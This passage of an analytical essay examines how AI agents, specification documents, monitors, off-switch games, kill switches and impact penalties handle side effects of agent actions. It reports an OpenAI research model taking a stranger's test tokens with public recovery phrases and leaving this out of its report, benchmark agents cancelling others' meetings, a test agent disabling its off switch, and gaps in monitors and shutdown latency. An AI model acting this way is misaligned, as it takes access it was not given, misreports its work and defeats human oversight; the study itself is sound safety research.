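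The preference for reversible steps is useful because it requires less foresight. An agent that copies file 2 before emptying it can restore the contents without knowing who needed them. But it must still recognise that emptying a file is destructive, and the copy won't help a program that reads the empty file overnight. Some steps also look more reversible than they are. An agent can put a cancelled meeting back on the calendar, but by then half the team may have made other plans.

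The same version requires a "scope of autonomy", an understanding between user and model about which smaller goals the model may pursue on its own, which side effects are acceptable and when it has to stop and ask. In an example about a business trip to London, the model proposes a budget of $4,000, a deadline of 24 hours and the use of one saved travel account, and asks the user to confirm before it books anything. OpenAI suggests storing such limits in a structured record, with fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and deadline, so that software can enforce them. Every scope must have a time limit, and any other agents the model brings in must work under the same scope.

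A model may not go outside its scope, even if that seems to be in the user's interest, and has to ask for a wider one instead. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that users have to confirm every trivial step, because users would get used to approving everything.

This is a sensible way to protect the user. It does less to protect other people, because they take no part in the agreement. OpenAI does ask models to avoid disrupting non-users, but it defines a "bad surprise" by what the user might not have intended. In the ClashBench run where an agent cancelled a team's meeting to free up a room, the user got the room they wanted, and it was the team who had the bad surprise.

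### The move from root level to user level

OpenAI gives each part of the Model Spec a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation. A user-level rule is a default that users, or the developers of the products they use, can explicitly switch off. The 2025 version put the principle on side effects at root level.

OpenAI published a major revision of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The revision arranges the guidance under five values, one of which is minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this includes taking account of the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. The word "foreseeable"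 limits this requirement, since a model with no information about the nightly program can't foresee the program's failure.

According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the revision also moved the side-effects principle to user level and added clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions line by line on his blog, thezvi, regretted the demotion. He also passed on the opposite view from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that the move makes no functional difference given what users could already do. Mowshowitz thought the new document as a whole was much like the old one in practice.

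The second view seems right for a user's own property. Users could already accept particular side effects by including them in the scope. A default also works the same way at either level until someone overrides it, and people who ask for a merged file don't usually mention side effects.

The change matters more when a user tells an agent to finish the job without worrying about what else it affects. Under the 2025 version, the agent still had to minimize unapproved side effects. Now the user can waive that protection, even for colleagues and strangers who have no say. The remaining root-level rules, such as those against breaking the law or exposing private information, protect outsiders from some of the worst outcomes, but they might not protect the team's meeting.

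Two examples from the revised document show that a broad permission still has limits. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and must tell the user that it failed and ask whether they will pay. In the other example, a user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's regular invoices below $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change from one month to the next, the model must stop, even though the payment is within the permission as written, because such a change is a common sign of fraud.

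The invoice example comes closest to a harm model because it links something an agent can observe to a loss the agent would cause. It works because OpenAI already knew about this kind of fraud and could write down the warning sign, which nobody has done for most files and meetings.

OpenAI kept one root-level rule about side effects, which requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a test or a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. Mowshowitz found it odd that the rule mentions only side effects rather than all effects. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

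### Does a language model already know what harm is?

There is a good argument that these documents don't need to explain harm in much detail. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) makes it briefly using Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human. Nobody could have programmed that law in the traditional way because "harm" is too poorly defined, but a language model can understand it anyway. Anthropic similarly expects Claude to reason with human concepts because it learned from human text, and wants Claude to understand most situations well enough to write any necessary rules itself.

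Bai and colleagues tested language models on 438 pairs of answers, asking which was more helpful, honest or harmless. Larger models that reasoned step by step first did nearly as well as preference models trained on human labels. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu and colleagues replaced the list of principles with roughly one, to do what is best for humanity. The largest models still became harmless chatbots on the whole, although more detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms. Such a general principle could hardly have worked unless the models already had a fairly rich idea of what is good and bad for people.

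But in these experiments the model was judging text, and it could usually see the harm in the text itself. An agent has to predict harm in a place it may know little about. One way to write the expected harm of an action is:

H(a) = Σᵢ P(i | a) × wᵢ

Here a is the action, and i stands for each thing it could damage. P(i | a) is the probability that the action damages i, and wᵢ is how bad that would be. Suppose the agent estimates a 10% chance that emptying file 2 will break a report and gives a broken report a weight of 50. The report then adds 5 to the total. If the agent overlooks the report, the report adds nothing, even if its weight should have been 5,000.

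The factors in Anthropic's constitution are mostly advice about how much weight to give different harms. Probability is also on the list, but an agent told to consider the probability of harm still has to estimate it. General knowledge is enough for any current model to predict that deleting a live database will upset someone, but a model's training doesn't include the fact that tonight's payroll depends on one particular table.

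Written principles can tell an agent to look for possible damage. OpenAI recommends dry runs, which give an agent a way to discover it, and both companies tell their models to ask when a request is unclear. But this advice is general, and an agent can follow it only if it suspects there is something to find. Even then, looking sometimes doesn't help, as with the delayed payment requests in Li's study.

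An agent can also think about harm, predict it fairly well and still act wrongly. *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*, a Vietnamese news article, relays OpenAI's account of a case from June 26, 2026. A research model from the GPT-5.6 series had to deploy a program on Sepolia, a test network for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It needed test tokens to pay the transaction fees, but the free services that provide them didn't work. The model wrote code to try publicly exposed recovery phrases, each of which can unlock a wallet. It checked 362 addresses and found one with enough tokens.

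Before spending a stranger's Sepolia tokens on the fees, the model considered whether this would be unethical. It reasoned that the wallet looked abandoned, since its recovery phrase was public, and that Sepolia tokens have no real value. It then spent the tokens and left both the search and the wallet out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the incident on September 25, when it extended its monitoring to older records.

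The model's forecast was reasonably accurate, since nobody lost real money. OpenAI concluded that a model can judge an action to be nearly harmless and then treat its own judgement as permission, although the owner never agreed. A more accurate harm model would not have fixed this, but a strict scope might have, because OpenAI's rules require approval for any action outside the scope, however harmless it seems. Anthropic's approach is more exposed to this mistake, because consent is one factor among eight and an agent could decide that a loss is small enough to justify acting without it.

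### Telling a failure to foresee from a failure to care

An agent can cause damage because it fails to recognize the danger, because it predicts the harm but doesn't care, or because it never considers damage it could have predicted. "Caring" here means only that a predicted harm changes what the agent does. A benchmark that checks only the final state can't distinguish these cases, because the result on the disk is the same in each.

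Two additions to a benchmark would help. The first is to stop a run just before the damaging action, give a copy of the agent the same information, and ask the copy what the action will affect. The question has to go to a copy because it could make the original agent more careful. The second is to run the task again with the missing fact stated outright, for example that another program reads file 2 every night.

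| Can the copy predict the damage? | Does the agent still cause it after learning the fact? | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | It did not foresee the damage |
| Yes | No | It could have foreseen the damage but did not consider it |
| Yes | Yes | It gave the damage too little weight |
| No | Yes | Both foresight and weight |

The added text must state only a fact, without suggesting that the user minds. An agent that reads "Please be careful with file 2" learns both that there is a danger and that the user minds, so either could explain a better result. In the third row, an agent might go ahead for a good reason, so the tester has to choose cases where people agree that the damage wasn't worth it.

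Existing studies cover parts of this test, and their results differ. In SEAM, the proprietary models' remaining harm disappeared once the researchers stated the hazard, which puts those cases in the first or second row. In ClashBench, agents often identified the conflict and interfered anyway. That looks more like the third row, although an agent can notice that another job holds a file without predicting what its owner will lose. Ji and colleagues found that agents acted about as often on shared systems as on contained ones, which could mean that the agents gave the extra danger little weight or never considered it.

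A developer could run a more direct test by training two copies of one model. The first would get more constitutional training on how seriously to take harm to others, and the second would get more practice at predicting what commands do to a system. The first copy should improve more if the main problem is that the model gives too little weight to harm to others. If the second improves more, rewriting the constitution is unlikely to help much.

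## What can monitoring and shutdown catch without a model of harm?

A monitor, or a person with an off switch, could save file 2 even if the agent had not foreseen the damage or had given it no weight, because neither safeguard relies on the agent's judgement. But the monitor or person still has to know enough to recognise the damage.

### What monitors compare behaviour with

Some monitors compare an agent's actions with a list of forbidden acts, some with a record of normal behaviour, and some with a forecast of the consequences. The script that empties file 2 tests all three well, assuming the agent has permission to edit the file and the nightly program still reads it.

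A list of forbidden actions catches the script only if somebody has listed what the script does. A rule against deleting files doesn't cover emptying them. Someone could forbid agents to empty any file without asking, but programs empty log and scratch files all day, so the monitor would interrupt a great deal of harmless work. Each rule is also based on a forecast somebody already made, such as that deleting a live database would hurt people. The monitor can apply the rule without any harm model, but only to the cases the rule covers.

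A monitor that looks for unusual behaviour doesn't need anyone to predict the particular accident. It would probably flag an agent that emptied 4,000 files in a minute, but emptying one small file wouldn't look unusual. The monitor might flag the nightly program when it fails, which would help whoever has to fix it but wouldn't prevent the failure.

A forecasting monitor could do better if the machine keeps a log of which programs open which files. It could then predict that file 2 will be empty when tonight's program opens it. Such a monitor has a harm model, even if its builders don't call it that, and the model would be useless here without the log.

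| Permitted action | List of forbidden acts | Normal behaviour | Forecast of consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empties file 2 | No flag | Probably no flag | Flag, if it has the access log |
| Empties 4,000 unwanted scratch files | No flag | Flag | No flag |
| Deletes a live database | Flag, if listed | Probably a flag | Flag |
| Opens a harmless new folder | No flag | Possibly a flag | No flag |

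### A monitor with a list of harms

The monitoring framework *AgentDoG*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses a list of harms as well as one of bad behaviours. Its models check the record of an agent's run for unsafe steps. If they find one, they also label where the risk came from, how the agent failed and which of ten types of harm resulted. The types include privacy, financial, psychological and reputational harm. None of the ten clearly covers lost data, so an emptied file would have to count as damage to "system integrity" or as a functional failure.

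The laboratory tested its monitors on 500 runs that used tools absent from the training data. Half of the runs were unsafe. The smallest model correctly classified 92.8% of the runs as safe or unsafe. It identified the right type of harm in 58.4% of the unsafe runs, compared with 38.0% for the best general-purpose model. GPT-5.2 had a wider gap between the two tasks, classifying 90.0% of runs correctly but identifying the right type of harm in only 30.8% of the unsafe ones. Some of these errors may come from overlapping categories. Still, a monitor can apparently detect bad conduct, such as obeying an instruction hidden in a web page, without being able to identify the harm.

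A later paper, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), reports results on a new set of 1,000 runs. The original monitor's accuracy fell to 64.0% and GPT-5.2's to 69.0%, so the new runs are evidently harder. The published error rates imply that the original monitor caught about 440 of the 497 unsafe runs but also flagged about 300 of the 503 safe ones. The best new version reached 78.4%, which works out to about 120 missed unsafe runs and 95 false alarms. About half of the test runs were unsafe, which is unlikely in real use. If 1 run in 100 were unsafe, a monitor with the new version's error rates would raise about 25 false alarms for every unsafe run it caught.

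Some evidence suggests that learning about harm improves a monitor. The 78.4% version had learned to give both verdicts and more detailed labels, while a model of the same size that specialised in verdicts reached 72.4%. The detailed labels also cover causes and failures, so learning about harm may explain only part of the difference. The 78.4% version named the type of harm correctly in only 28.4% of cases. A version that specialised in the labels did so in 62.9% of cases, but identified how the agent had failed in only 27.5%.

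*AgentDoG 1.5* added a type for legal, compliance and audit problems to the list of harms, to cover agents that keep information between sessions and need approval for some actions. The tests can't show what else the list is missing, because the software that generates the test runs picks a type of harm from the list and builds a run around it.

These monitors can also act too late, because they judge a run as a whole. In one use that *AgentDoG 1.5* proposes, the monitor checks the run before the agent delivers its final answer. That can stop a harmful answer, but it can't prevent the agent from deleting a file ten steps earlier.

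### The off-switch game

Shutting an agent down prevents only later damage, so someone must first recognise that damage is under way or about to start. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent has reason to let a person decide whether to shut it down.

In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to the person it works for. U can be positive or negative, and the robot knows only how likely each value is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0. The game defines a rational person as one who allows the action when U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off.

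Suppose an agent wants to delete an old archive. There is an 80% chance that nobody needs it, in which case the freed space is worth 10. There is a 20% chance that it holds the only copy of something important, in which case deleting it costs 30. The agent's options are worth:

Act at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

Switch itself off: 0

Propose and wait: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is worth 6 more than acting at once, because the person blocks the deletion exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

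The agent in this example doesn't need its own model of harm, because the person knows which archives matter. Calling her "rational" therefore assumes that she is right about the archive every time, not just that she thinks clearly. Suppose instead that she barely reads the requests and approves 90% of them, whether or not the archive matters. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so even an agent that cared only about her interests would do slightly better to delete the archive without asking.

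Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise this problem. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also model an adult who makes mistakes, and who allows the action with probability:

P(allow) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Her choices become more random as β increases. With β = 10, she would allow the harmless deletion about 73% of the time and the harmful one about 5% of the time, and waiting would still be worth about 5.6. In this model, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. This describes carelessness fairly well but not ignorance, because someone who has never heard of the nightly program will confidently approve emptying file 2, however much depends on it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of human error and describes the original's mathematical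 assumptions as typically unrealistic.

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the agent knows which version the deletion script suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the script has these values:

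| | Script for 1.0 | Script for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the agent always asks but can't tell the overseer which script it has, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the agent instead runs the 1.0 script without asking and asks only about the 2.0 script, the average rises to 1.75. So a perfectly rational overseer can make things worse when she lacks information that the agent has.

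The agent could remedy this by telling her what it has observed. Garber and colleagues show that if it can pass on everything, the two lose nothing by leaving the decision to her. In this example the average would be 2, because she would approve only the matching scripts. The remedy doesn't help with file 2 if neither of them knows about the nightly program.

### When stopping does the damage

The original game gives switching off a value of 0. That is reasonable for an action that has not started, but stopping an action halfway can be worse than either finishing it or never starting it.

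An agent moving 1,000 customer records to a new system might copy each record and then delete the original. If someone stops it after 600 records, the new system has 600 customers and the old one has 400. Staff who use the old system will tell most callers they have no account. If the stop comes between a copy and a deletion, one customer is in both systems and may receive two bills. The game in Garber and colleagues' paper allows for such cases because the value of not acting can depend on the situation.

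Careful design can prevent much of this. A database can treat a group of changes as a single transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. When an agent is moving records between two systems, it can copy everything, check the copies, and only then delete the originals. If it is stopped before it starts deleting, the old system is still intact. The Model Spec's advice to plan for interruptions has the same purpose, and an agent can follow it without knowing who uses the records.

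The person who can shut the agent down has a harder decision. Stopping it at once may be right if it is copying the wrong records, but may cause the only serious damage if it is copying the right ones too slowly. She has to compare the damage from continuing with the damage from stopping, and an alarm labeled only "unusual activity" gives her no estimate of either.

### How fast is a stop?

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models running on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

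In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains that every research job has an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether that number still has permission. After a stop order, the software refuses the request, with a delay of up to 35 seconds. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permission checks that reduces the load on the system. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. A failure of Control Room also stops the models, because all requests then fail.

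A computer can delete a small file in a few thousandths of a second, and an agent that issued one command a second could issue 35 more after the shutdown order. Control Room also cuts off only the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process around the model may continue to run. A folder-deleting script that the agent had already started could therefore finish after the model is cut off, unless something else stops it.

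The comparison is slightly unfair, because OpenAI built Control Room for research jobs, not for agents working on customers' files. For damage that builds up slowly, such as a week of harassing messages, 35 seconds is very fast. But the 35 seconds start only after a person or system decides to stop the job, and that decision can take much longer. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes an incident in September 2026, before Control Room, in which a monitor raised an alert and a person acknowledged it. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, which led to confusion about whether it should stop at all. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Control Room would have sped up the shutdown itself without settling whether to order one.

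OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alert. This approach is sensible, but layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If the agent, the monitor and the reviewer all lack the same fact about file 2, adding another reviewer who also lacks it won't help.

### Repairing the damage

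When it is too late to stop an action, someone may still be able to repair its effects. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied how an agent should do this. They describe recovery as a sequence of actions τ that leads from a harmful state to a safe one. The agent should choose the policy π that earns the highest expected score:

maximise E[R(τ)] over π, provided that the final state is in S_safe

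R(τ) measures how well people would think the agent had handled the recovery, and S_safe is the set of states that count as safe. An agent can usually reach a safe state in several ways. For example, if it has installed malicious software, it could disconnect the computer from the network, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and start again.

To find out what people value in a recovery plan, the team had a language model write 775 descriptions of accidents, along with plans for recovering from them. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices. The team drew eight criteria from their answers: thoroughness, focus on the core problem, likelihood of success, speed, prevention of a repeat, avoidance of new harm, communication, and respect for the user's choices. A larger group then judged 1,130 pairs of plans and tended to prefer quick, narrow fixes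 to thorough or long-term ones.

The team used these judgements to train a small model to score recovery plans. When something went wrong, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted ten plans and carried out the one with the highest score. The test had 50 tasks on a Linux desktop, some limited to 15 steps and others to 50. In one task, the agent had posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a company's public chat channel. It deleted the message, checked who still had access, posted the file in the right channel and told the people concerned what had happened.

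People compared the resulting recoveries with those of the same agent without the scoring model. The scoring model gave the agent a 120-point lead on a scale like the one for chess ratings, which means people would prefer the recovery made with the scoring model about 67% of the time. Giving a general-purpose model the eight criteria in writing was less effective, at 61%. The advantage was clearest on the tasks with 15 steps.

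These figures measure which recovery people preferred, not how much damage the agent repaired. People also disagreed about what a good recovery is. On 130 pairs that two people judged independently, their agreement was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some harm can't be repaired. Colleagues who have already read the salaries still know them after the message is deleted, and in Zhong and colleagues' collection of file accidents, many users never recovered all their data.

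Li and colleagues also leave detection to a separate classifier, which they assume labels every state as harmful or safe. The agent therefore needs one judgement about harm to begin the recovery and another to end it. If nobody notices that file 2 is empty, the recovery never begins, and the last good backup may expire.

### Asking whether anyone can undo it

Critics of safety by prohibition argue more broadly that people write rules for the failures they can imagine, so an agent can obey every rule while nothing in the system checks whether it is harming someone who can't correct the harm. For example, a program that ranks job applicants can follow all its rules and still favour men, and a rejected woman can't appeal against a ranking she never sees. The critics want the system to check, before every significant action, whether the action is hard to reverse and what it would destroy that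 nobody could rebuild.

Human overseers can ask who an action will affect, but this helps only if the system sends them the right cases and they have the time and information to find the answer. A competent administrator who reads a request to empty a file will wonder who uses it. But if no rule or monitor flags the script, she never sees it, and if it is her two-hundredth request of the day, she may approve it out of habit. In the hiring case, she could examine each ranking without seeing the pattern across them.

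The proposed check still makes sense for files, for the same reason that the Model Spec favors reversible steps. But reversibility is weaker as a general test of harm. Most emails are irreversible once sent but do no harm, so an agent that stopped before every irreversible action would be nearly useless. A company can reverse an unfair refusal of credit, but the applicant may have lost a home by then. The check is a small harm model whose main variable is reversibility, and it needs others, such as who depends on the thing affected and how much.

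### Actions that cannot wait

An agent can use the answer to such a question only if it can delay the action until the answer arrives. Many digital actions can be delayed, because software can hold a command until someone approves it. Software can also limit how many commands run each minute or restore an earlier copy of the machine.

It can also test the command on an exact copy of the machine, since a computer's files and programs are data. Suppose the agent runs its script on the copy and leaves the copy running until morning. The nightly program fails there first, revealing damage that nobody had predicted. Someone still has to pick out that failure from the night's harmless changes. The test also can't show effects beyond the machine, such as a customer's reaction to an email.

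Physical actions are harder to pause for approval or test in advance. A robot carrying a hot pan can't wait for approval while a child runs towards it. Its designers can test it in a simulated kitchen, but the simulation only estimates how the pan will slide and what the child will do. If the robot's sensors miss the child, even a perfect rule about children and hot pans won't help. Nobody can restore the room from an earlier copy if something breaks.

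Stopping isn't always safe, either. A robot arm that freezes may leave the pan it is holding above someone's head, and a drone that cuts its motors falls. Engineers can program the drone to land when told to stop, but over a crowded street it also has to choose where to land, and it can't do that safely without some representation of the people below.

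## Can harm be measured as change in what remains possible?

If the drone's designers tried to list everything it must not land on, they would soon leave something out. Researchers proposed impact measures to avoid the need for such a list. An impact measure gives a number for how much an action changes the world, and the agent receives that number as a penalty, whether or not anyone has said the change is bad. Vases, files and bones are all easier to damage than to repair, so an agent that avoids large, lasting changes might avoid most harm, including kinds its designers never thought of.

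Most impact measures share a form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) set out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. At each step, the agent receives:

r(s, a) − β × d(s′; b)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for the task and s′ is the state the agent has reached. The baseline b is a state to compare s′ with, such as the room as it would be if the agent had done nothing. The deviation d measures how far s′ is from b, and the weight β sets how large the penalty is for that deviation.

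A penalty is more flexible than a ban. A ban on irreversible changes would stop the cooking robot from ever making an omelette. A penalty lets it break eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, while still discouraging it from walking through the vase to save a few seconds. This works only if the designer chooses d, b and β well, and researchers have had trouble with all three.

### Counting the states an agent can still reach

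The simplest deviation measure counts how many things differ from the baseline. It assigns the same penalty to sliding a box across the floor as to jamming it into a corner where nobody can get it out. A better measure would account for how hard a change is to undo.

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as:

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance outcomes, and "max" means the agent uses the best policy for reaching y. If γ is 0.99 and the agent needs ten steps to glue the vase together, the reachability of the unbroken vase is about 0.90. If the vase can't be glued back together, the reachability is 0.

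One could set the penalty at 1 − R(s′; b), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so after breaking one vase the agent pays nothing extra for breaking ninety-nine more. Relative reachability averages over the set S of all possible states instead:

d(s′; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; s) − R(s′; s), 0)

One measure of harm averages, over every possible state, how much harder that state is to reach from where the agent is than from the baseline. States that are easier to reach count as zero.

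Suppose a room has two vases and four places where the robot can stand. Each vase is either whole or broken, so the room has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. Let γ be 1, so that only permanent losses count. The robot can reach all 16 states from the untouched room, because it can break either vase at any time. After breaking one vase it can reach only 8, so the penalty is 0.5. After breaking both it can reach only 4, so the penalty is 0.75.

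The penalty now grows with the damage, but not in proportion to it. In a room with many vases, each breakage halves the number of states that can still be reached, so the first broken vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. A robot that has broken nine vases therefore has little reason to avoid breaking the tenth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, since people care about some far more than others. This could correct the problem, but someone would have to supply the weights.

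### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how well the agent could still pursue goals other than its own. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced it in *Conservative Agency*. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which the agent does not pursue, and the agent learns a Q-value for each one. In the version that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent's reward is:

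R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the task reward, n is the number of auxiliary goals, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could pursue goal i after taking action a. The penalty is the average change in these abilities, multiplied by a weight λ, which serves the same purpose as β.

Suppose an agent earns a task reward of 1.0 for deleting a source file, perhaps because that leaves a tidier folder, and 0.9 for keeping it. The two auxiliary goals are to sort the user's photos, which doesn't involve the file, and to rebuild a report from the file. Keeping the file changes nothing, so it carries no penalty.

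| | Keep the file | Delete the file |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Ability to sort the photos | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ability to rebuild the report | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average change in ability | 0 | 0.35 |
| Total with λ = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.825 |
| Total with λ = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.965 |

The agent keeps the file at a weight of 0.5 and deletes it at 0.1. The two options are equal at about 0.29. If the designer removes the goal of rebuilding the report, the penalty disappears and the agent deletes the file at any weight. Adding irrelevant goals also weakens the protection. Eight more goals that don't involve the file reduce the average change to 0.07, and the agent then keeps the file only if the weight is above about 1.4.

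The designer no longer has to list everything that matters, but the choice of auxiliary goals can matter just as much. Turner and his coauthors hoped that random goals would work, because an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. Spilled paint, for example, gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor. On AXRP, Turner gave the extreme case of an agent that dies and can no longer pursue any goal. He also said that when he wrote the 2019 paper, he had no formal explanation of why random goals should protect the things people care about.

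AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that expects someone to shut it down can increase its ability to pursue almost any goal by disabling its off switch. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this, and when Turner and colleagues tested a version that counted only losses, the agent did disable its switch. The drawback of penalizing gains is that it also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

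### Leaving room for future tasks

Relative reachability and AUP began as formulas that seemed to match people's intuitions about impact. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) started instead from a reason to care about side effects, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, a robot that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it for a dinner party.

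The agent therefore earns an extra reward for the future tasks it could still complete from its current state:

r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete that task from state s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal.

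This reward has an unwelcome consequence. If a person is about to eat a sandwich, every future task that involves the sandwich is about to become impossible, so the agent gains by taking the sandwich away. To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary second agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, and has ended up in the baseline state b:

r_aux(s, b) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(b))]

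The real agent now earns the reward for a task only once both agents would have completed it. If the real agent needs three steps and the idle agent needs five, the real agent earns γ⁵. If the person has eaten the sandwich in the baseline, the idle agent can never complete the sandwich tasks, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the sandwich.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without chance events, an agent with this reward and no other task does best by following the default policy. In such a world, the method also creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Chance makes the comparison harder. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will walk in and knock over the vase. The agent should let the vase break if the person was going to come in, but should not break it itself if the person wasn't. To do this, the agent would need to know what would have happened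 on this particular occasion, not just the average outcome.

The argument from future tasks also leaves out some victims. On AXRP, Krakovna said that side effects wouldn't matter in a throwaway environment, where nobody would want anything done afterwards. But a robot that kills a bird harms it even if nobody would ever have given the robot a task involving birds.

### Compared with what?

A badly chosen baseline can make an agent do damage that it would not have done without any penalty.

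The obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as the agent found it. This works if nothing changes except through the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and has a reason to stop other people from changing things. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square, which it can reach just as fast without touching the dish. Agents with no penalty left the sushi alone most of the time. Agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility, with a starting-state baseline, took it off the belt, because once the customer had eaten it they could no longer reach any state that included it.

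Inaction from the start is a better baseline for the restaurant. Here b is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own good work. In another of the 2018 tests, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell off the end and broke. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an unbroken vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. On AXRP, Filan gave Turner a more extreme example, in which an agent cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

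Turner and his coauthors proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it whole, so the agent has no reason to put it back. But this stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later. By the time it lands, it would break no matter what the agent did at that step, so the baseline includes the breakage and the agent is not penalized. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent simulates doing nothing for a while after either taking the action or not, and compares the outcomes. The agent is then penalized for the broken vase when it lets go.

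Rollouts don't help if the task requires an action that would lead to harm. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to go to the shop. Once it opens the front door, the wind will knock over a vase indoors unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. From then on, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so closing the door wouldn't reduce the penalty, and the agent leaves it open. If the baseline were inaction from the start, the agent would have a reason to close the door.

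Doing nothing can also be dangerous. On a winding road, a car will crash if its controller does nothing. Krakovna's team noted in 2018 that a stepwise penalty would not apply when the controller spills coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) add that such a controller might even treat letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive option.

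Krakovna's team preferred the stepwise baseline in 2018, but by 2020 they recommended a baseline of inaction from the start. They would rely on the task reward to protect good work, for example by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase stays whole, not just when it rescues the vase. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object that many tasks have no final state to reward. A reward large enough to protect the result may also lead the agent to ignore the damage it does along the way, and an agent that continues to receive reward after it finishes has a reason to resist shutdown.

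One proposal is to use a causal model to separate the consequences of a completed task from the by-products of completing it. The agent would leave the consequences alone and clean up the by-products, such as a door it had left open. This distinction seems right, but an agent that can draw it already has much of what a harm model would contain.

### Tests in small worlds

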